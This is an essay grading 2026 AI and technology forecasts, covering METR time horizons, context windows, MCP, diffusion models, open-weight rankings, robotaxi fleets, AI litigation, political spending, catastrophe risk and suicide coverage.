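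Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. They added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main result from the technology news site The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

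A 40-hour week is twice Williams's threshold, so his forecast came true. It is also a little over three doublings from Opus 4.5's horizon in about a year, close to the pace of one doubling every four months. Cotra's revised guess may prove too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months at the new rate, and 40 hours was the upper end of the range she abandoned in March.

The exact figure is still uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would turn 40 hours into anything from 17 to 92 hours, so Williams could still be wrong if the human times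 are badly overestimated. Accounting for failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

A model that passes the 20-hour mark can't necessarily do two and a half days of an engineer's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions. The people METR times also know no more about the project than a new hire would, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

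Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam's comparison doesn't overturn the forecast, because an 80% success rate is stricter than Williams's 50% and the companies' data cover messy research work as well as tidy software tasks. But it suggests that the result is a limited guide to how much work AI can take over.

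METR found a similar weakness when it tested models' judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, although Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close.

Time horizons may also mean less as they get longer. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts and work on them at once. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down. But she thinks it might work for a surprising number of software projects, since AI agents could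 keep far more detailed records than human teams do, and she leaves open how far the approach will go.

### Context windows

Williams gave an 80% chance that frontier models' context windows, the amount of text they can process at once, would still be only around one million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Longer windows are expensive because of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. A text of *n* tokens has about *n*²/2 pairs of tokens to relate. One million tokens make about 500 billion pairs, and ten million make 100 times as many. The model also stores data for every token, so memory use grows in proportion to length. Developers can save money by having the model skip some pairs, but it may then miss an important connection. Models also tend to get less accurate as the input grows, since a relevant detail has more irrelevant text around it.

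In the comments at Understanding AI, one of the guest contributors agreed with the forecast but gave another reason, which was that developers were gaining more from managing a full context window than from enlarging it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, automatically compacts a conversation that gets too long, replacing earlier material with a shorter version so that work can continue. OpenAI offers developers a similar function. A reply in the thread added that poor performance on long texts creates demand for compaction, which in turn makes fixing that performance less urgent.

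Compaction also resolves an apparent conflict between two of Williams's forecasts. An agent doing a week's worth of work may read and write far more than a million tokens, but it doesn't need to keep them all in its context window at once. However, a summary can leave out a detail that matters later.

Williams's forecast of context windows "around one million" tokens is loose. It would arguably still hold if windows grew to two million tokens, but not if they generally grew to ten million. The newsletter has not yet graded the forecast. A fair test would compare the limits of several leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, rather than rely on a single model with a huge window. Meta advertised ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, months before Williams made his forecast, but that model was not at the frontier in other respects.

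### The Model Context Protocol

Andrew Lee gave a 90% chance that major AI companies would stop investing in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this open standard in November 2024 so that developers would not have to build a separate connection between every AI application and every outside service. A company sets up an MCP server for a service such as its calendar or database. The server provides a list of actions it can perform, and the application puts that list in the model's context window. When the model outputs a request for an action, the application passes it to the server and returns the result to the model.

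Those lists take up space in the context window even when the model doesn't use them. Models have also become good enough at programming to read a service's documentation and write code that connects to it directly, which makes a special standard less necessary. One reader of the newsletter expected MCP to lose popularity in 2026. Another defended it as a standard that doesn't depend on any one company's model, and argued that such standards protect customers from monopolies, at least in Europe.

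Even if the technical case against MCP is right, 90% is very high. Companies often keep investing in a standard long after something better appears, because their customers have built on it. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and Block, a payments company. This suggests that at least two major AI companies still saw a use for MCP, though it could also be Anthropic's first step away from it. The newsletter has not graded the forecast, and "stop investing" will be hard to judge from outside, since a company can keep MCP working in its products while putting no new effort into it.

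### Text diffusion models

Williams gave a 75% chance that text diffusion models would reach the mainstream. Most language models write one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the previous ones. A text diffusion model starts with a whole passage of blanks or random tokens and improves it over several rounds, changing many tokens in each. An ordinary model needs 1,000 steps to write 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model might finish in 50 rounds, though each round takes more computation because the model processes the entire passage.

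Diffusion models are attractive for their speed, especially for jobs such as editing code, where a user is waiting and the model may need to change the middle of a text. Using fewer rounds makes output faster but causes more mistakes, because the model picks many tokens at once and can't adjust each one to fit the others. Developers have also spent years making ordinary models cheaper to run, and a diffusion model can't use all of the same techniques.

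Williams's forecast requires only one established lab to release a diffusion model for mainstream use. When he wrote, the start-up Inception was already selling diffusion models, and Google had shown an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. The forecast is easier to satisfy than its headline suggests, because a regular Google product based on that work would be enough even if almost everyone kept using ordinary models. This forecast is also still ungraded.

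### American and Chinese open-weight models

Florian Brand gave a 60% chance that American open-weight models would catch up with Chinese ones. A December 3 comparison by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, comes close to settling the forecast. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

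| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Amazon Ergo (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| Weights became public | November 4 | December 1 |
| Lag when the weights came out | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on December 3 | 93 days | 177 days |

These were the best open-weight models from each country, and the American one was 84 days further behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in 2024, so by this measure the gap between the leading American open-weight model and the best closed models had grown since then.

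American companies did make an effort. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a major US lab returned to open weights in the summer. But the Chinese models were improving too. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on a separate index of current models. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. To catch up with Kimi, an American open-weight model would have had to match some of the best closed models.

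Brand's headline doesn't define catching up, so a generous reader might count 323 as close enough to 337. But 84 days is a long time if time horizons double every 3.6 months, because they would grow by about 70%. Brand's forecast will probably fail unless another American open-weight model scores at least 337 before the end of December.

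## Forecasts on self-driving cars, courts, politics and public harm

Daniel Abreu Marques also wrote about competition between American and Chinese companies, but he expected China to overtake the United States. He gave a 55% chance that a Chinese company's worldwide robotaxi fleet would become larger than that of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company.

He thought Waymo's main problem was getting enough cars. He expected tariffs and politics to limit its supply from the Chinese automaker Zeekr, and did not expect Hyundai to build Waymo vehicles in volume until after 2026. Chinese companies could already mass-produce robotaxis, and Pony.ai had cut the cost of the parts in its newest model by 70%. When he wrote, Waymo had about 2,500 vehicles and Pony.ai, probably the largest Chinese operator, had around 1,000.

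| Company | Robotaxis in 2026 | Date of count | Goal for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | October 19 | 8,000 (reported) |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | September 30 | 3,500 |
| WeRide | more than 2,300 | October 31 | not known |

Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) notes that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes private. The count of 4,000 comes from DiMauro (2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), and the year-end goal comes from Stumpf (2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The Pony.ai figures come from its third-quarter results (Pony AI, 2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*).

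WeRide's own results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), give a total of about 4,100 vehicles, slightly more than Waymo's 4,000. But that total covers every WeRide vehicle that can drive itself without human supervision, including buses and street sweepers. The forecast is about robotaxis, and WeRide had only a little over half as many of those as Waymo.

Baidu's service, Apollo Go, is the hardest to rank by fleet size. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that it operated in 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter. If it had 4,000 cars, each would have averaged only 92 kilometers a day. WeRide's robotaxis in China average 21 trips a day. At that rate, each Apollo Go car would have driven 4.4 kilometers per trip, including the empty drive to each passenger. Baidu's fleet was therefore probably smaller than Waymo's, unless many of its cars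 stood idle.

The forecast will very likely fail. Even if Pony.ai meets its goal for December, it will have 500 fewer cars than Waymo had in October, and Waymo is still growing. Abreu Marques himself reported that Pony.ai was aiming for 3,000 vehicles and that Waymo would need 4,000 to 6,000 to reach its goal of one million rides a week, so his forecast required at least one company to deviate far from its plans.

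He was right that Chinese fleets would grow quickly. Pony.ai added nearly 1,800 robotaxis in nine months, more than Waymo added in almost ten, and Waymo's fleet went from 2.5 times the size of Pony.ai's to about 1.4 times. But a shortage of cars may not have been Waymo's only limit. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave a record of about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, but its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove.

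### Tesla's taxis and driverless cars for sale

Lee gave a 70% chance that Tesla would offer a truly driverless taxi service, with no Tesla employee anywhere in the car, to the general public in at least one city. Tesla had launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, but an employee monitored the car from the passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars had safety drivers.

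That standard allows remote help. Waymo's remote staff, for example, can advise a car that meets an unusual road layout, but the car drives itself. If a Tesla employee steered the car remotely, the service would meet Lee's wording about who is in the vehicle but would hardly be "driverless" in the ordinary sense. The service must also be open to the public, so a Tesla trial like Pony.ai's in Zagreb, which began carrying passengers without a driver in September 2026 but only by invitation, would not be enough.

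Lee was optimistic because Elon Musk tends to reach ambitious technical goals, even if late. Videos from mid-December 2025 had also shown Teslas on public roads with nobody inside. In January 2026, Musk announced that Tesla had begun giving rides in Austin without a safety monitor. Only a few cars in the fleet lacked monitors at first, so a customer might well get a supervised one.

Lee's forecast has probably come true, since it doesn't require a minimum number of cars. He expected Tesla to start small and thought technical and logistical problems would slow it as they had slowed Waymo, which began its first fully driverless service in 2020 and didn't bring commercial service to a second city until 2023. Tesla's Bay Area service still used human drivers in February 2026, which fits that expectation.

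Sophia Tung gave a 75% chance that consumers would be able to buy a fully autonomous car in 2026 and that the first would not be a Tesla. Her forecast requires what the industry calls level-four automation, in which the car needs nobody behind the wheel, at least within certain areas or conditions. At level two, the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road constantly. At level three, the person can look away but must take over when the car signals.

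Tung's leading candidate was Tensor, formerly called AutoX, a start-up working with the Vietnamese automaker VinFast. Tensor could gain a lot of attention by being first, even if its car drove itself only in a very small area. Tung thought Tesla had less reason to hurry because its customers already regarded their cars as more or less driverless, and full autonomy might make the company responsible for crashes. One Understanding AI reader expected Tesla to be first instead.

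Automakers are selling many cars with less automation, but these would not count toward Tung's forecast. WeRide, for example, had delivered more than 100,000 of its level-two and level-three systems by the end of September 2026. A level-four car might not clearly count if customers had paid a deposit but not received it. Tesla could also make its existing customers' cars fully autonomous with a software update. Tung's explanation suggests that this would count as Tesla getting there first, since she wrote of Tesla enabling driverless operation for its customers. If no company delivers a level-four car by the end of December, her forecast fails whatever Tesla does. The newsletter has not graded the forecast.

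### The end of the legal free-for-all

James Grimmelmann gave a 70% chance that the legal free-for-all of the early AI boom would be over. He expected courts to impose expensive penalties on companies that fail to take reasonable steps against easily predictable harms, but not to shut AI companies down. He thought one company might have to be ruined before the rest were persuaded, and he guessed it would be Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

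His main example was Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, and therefore legal, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims that summer, agreeing to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The case fits Grimmelmann's argument well, because the company kept the right to train its models but paid heavily for how it had obtained the books.

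A reader doubted that such penalties would matter, calling even $1.5 billion "trivial relative to the economic opportunity" and comparing it with the fines that large banks and tech companies routinely absorb. The objection has become stronger since. The settlement equaled nearly a third of Anthropic's expected revenue for 2025, but only about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

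However, a penalty can change a company's behavior without threatening its survival, as long as obeying the law costs less than the penalty. If the books cost $30 each, Anthropic could have bought all 500,000 for $15 million, or 1% of what it paid to settle. Even a rich company that knows this has good reason to buy its books. The reader's objection is more convincing where obeying the law would mean giving up a profitable product.

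The law on training is also less settled than Grimmelmann suggested when he wrote that courts in the US, the EU and the UK had all ruled training lawful. In another 2025 case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against a group of authors, but largely because they gave too little evidence of harm. He argued that a model could damage the market for books by flooding it with competing works, even if those works copied no existing book, and that this "market dilution" could defeat a fair use defense.

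Mass Law Blog objects to his theory because judges would have to choose between experts who disagree about how many AI works count as substitutes, how similar they must be and over what period. It adds that many earlier technologies also made art easier to produce without making anyone liable for copyright damages. If other judges accept the theory anyway, AI companies will again face lawsuits that threaten their main business.

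Outside copyright, events in 2026 mostly went the way Grimmelmann expected. In January, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits from families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. A California law that took effect the same month requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation harms them. By April, according to Stuff (2026), a Los Angeles jury had held Meta and YouTube responsible for the distress that the addictive design of their products caused a user. That case was about social media, but lawyers could make similar arguments about chatbots that encourage people to keep talking.

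These cases make it hard to argue that AI companies can ignore predictable harms without consequences. But for Grimmelmann's headline to be correct, the free-for-all must be "definitively over", and settlements don't bind other companies. A grader could reasonably call the forecast correct based on his explanation, but should probably call it wrong if holding him to that phrase.

### Money against the AI industry

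Charlie Guo gave a 70% chance that an anti-AI super PAC would raise at least $20 million. Two large super PACs already supported the industry. Leading the Future had more than $100 million from Silicon Valley investors, and Meta had put tens of millions into its own super PAC in California. Guo thought this imbalance could not last, because worries about AI were spreading in both parties. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz's 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

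Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, had already announced a potential counterweight, Public First, along with super PACs for each party. Guo had conceded to a reader that it would count toward the forecast despite the "anti-AI" label. He expected groups to push for limits on such things as AI-generated content and data center construction, not to try to abolish AI. His concession made the forecast much easier to fulfill, because an existing group only had to raise enough money.

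In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network, which alone equals Guo's threshold. "Anti-AI" describes the group poorly, since one of the largest AI companies was funding it. The reader who asked Guo about Public First had thought that Anthropic's employees might donate if the company went public. That reader agreed with Guo's 70% but gave the threshold as more than $30 million rather than $20 million.

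Public First Action is not a super PAC, but it can give money to the super PACs that work with it. If the newsletter treats the network as one group, as Guo's reply implies, his forecast came true in February. Under a stricter reading, a single super PAC would need to have $20 million in its accounts. Readers can check this because super PACs must report their donations to the Federal Election Commission.

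### AI and catastrophe

Steve Newman gave a 90% chance that AI would cause no catastrophe in 2026. He defined a catastrophe as an unusual physical or economic disaster that AI played a major role in enabling and that was far bigger than any earlier one of its kind. Biological, chemical and cyber attacks could all qualify.

Newman took the danger seriously because Anthropic had recently caught a group using its coding tools to carry out cyberattacks with little human supervision, and models were gaining skills that could help in other kinds of attack. But he thought people always take longer than expected to adopt a new technology, including for harm, and that AI companies were making their models harder to misuse.

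Under his definition, a cyberattack would have to be far worse than NotPetya to count as dramatically larger than past incidents. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, disabled companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage by the US government's estimate. AI would also have to be essential to the attack, so one in which criminals used a chatbot only to polish their emails would not qualify, however large it was.

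If the size of each year's worst cyberattack varied at random, with no trend, then after 30 years of records the chance that next year's would be the largest yet would be 1 in 31, or about 3%. The chance that it would be dramatically larger would be lower. Newman's remaining 10% also has to cover several other kinds of disaster, but it is high enough to allow for AI adding a fair amount to the risk.

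Cyberattacks did become more common in 2026. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. It found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the ones it had seen. AI may have been crucial to many of them, since some of the attackers might have lacked the time or skill to carry them out without it. But none was known to be dramatically larger than NotPetya.

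The rise in attacks shows a gap in Newman's definition, which covers only single incidents. Thousands of small attacks could together do more damage than one famous large one. The rise also weakens his argument that harmful uses take a long time to arrive, because attackers adopted AI agents quickly. His forecast still looks correct, with a few weeks of the year left.

### News coverage of suicide and suicide deaths

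Abi Olvera gave an 85% chance that news coverage linking AI to suicide would triple while suicides would not. She would count coverage as having tripled if media databases contained at least three times as many mentions of "AI" and "suicide" in 2026 as in 2025. She expected the US suicide rate, which had risen for most of the period since 2000 but dropped meaningfully in 2024, to stay level or fall.

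Her headline would be wrong about suicides only if they tripled, from about 49,000 a year in the United States to almost 150,000. That is close to impossible, so nearly all the uncertainty in the headline is about the news. Her explanation is stricter, because even a small increase in the suicide rate would contradict it.

Coverage had to triple in 2026 for Olvera's prediction to come true, and two events had already raised the 2025 total. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. In October, OpenAI disclosed that more than a million people a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *New data on suicide risks among ChatGPT users sparks online debate* describes the response to that figure. Many people saw it as a warning against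 relying on AI for emotional support, while others thought chatbots could help people who can't afford a therapist or face a long wait for one.

A count of mentions will also include articles that use both words without connecting them, such as a hospital story that mentions an AI scheduling tool and a suicide hotline. The result could change with the database, since some add new publications every year. Olvera didn't name one, so the newsletter will have to choose a database and should use the same list of publications for both years.

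More articles don't necessarily mean more cases. The researchers who wrote for Stuff reviewed 71 news articles about chatbots and mental health crises that described only 36 cases, including suicides, psychosis-like symptoms and stays in psychiatric hospitals. The articles were also no substitute for clinical records, because journalists tend to cover the most dramatic cases and often know little about a person's medical history.

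Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* goes further and argues that the lawsuits against AI companies assume a better understanding of suicide than anyone has. Clinicians often can't predict suicide even in their own patients. That is a good reason for caution about blaming a chatbot for any single death, but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer even though they can't predict which smokers will get it.

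The national suicide rate can't answer that question. If suicides happened independently at a constant underlying rate, chance alone would move the annual total by about 220 in a typical year (the square root of 49,000). An additional 100 deaths to which chatbots contributed would therefore be undetectable in the total, and any deaths that chatbots prevented would hide the effect further. Olvera could be right about the rate even if AI had contributed to some deaths.

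The final figures will also arrive too late for the newsletter's year-end grading. A coroner or medical examiner has to decide whether each death was a suicide, which can take months if the decision depends on toxicology tests. States then send their records to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which assigns each death a standard cause and publishes provisional counts. Those counts rise as late records come in, so the early counts for the most recent months are too low, which favors Olvera's forecast. The agency usually publishes final figures about a year after the year ends, so the final count for 2026 should appear around the end of 2027.
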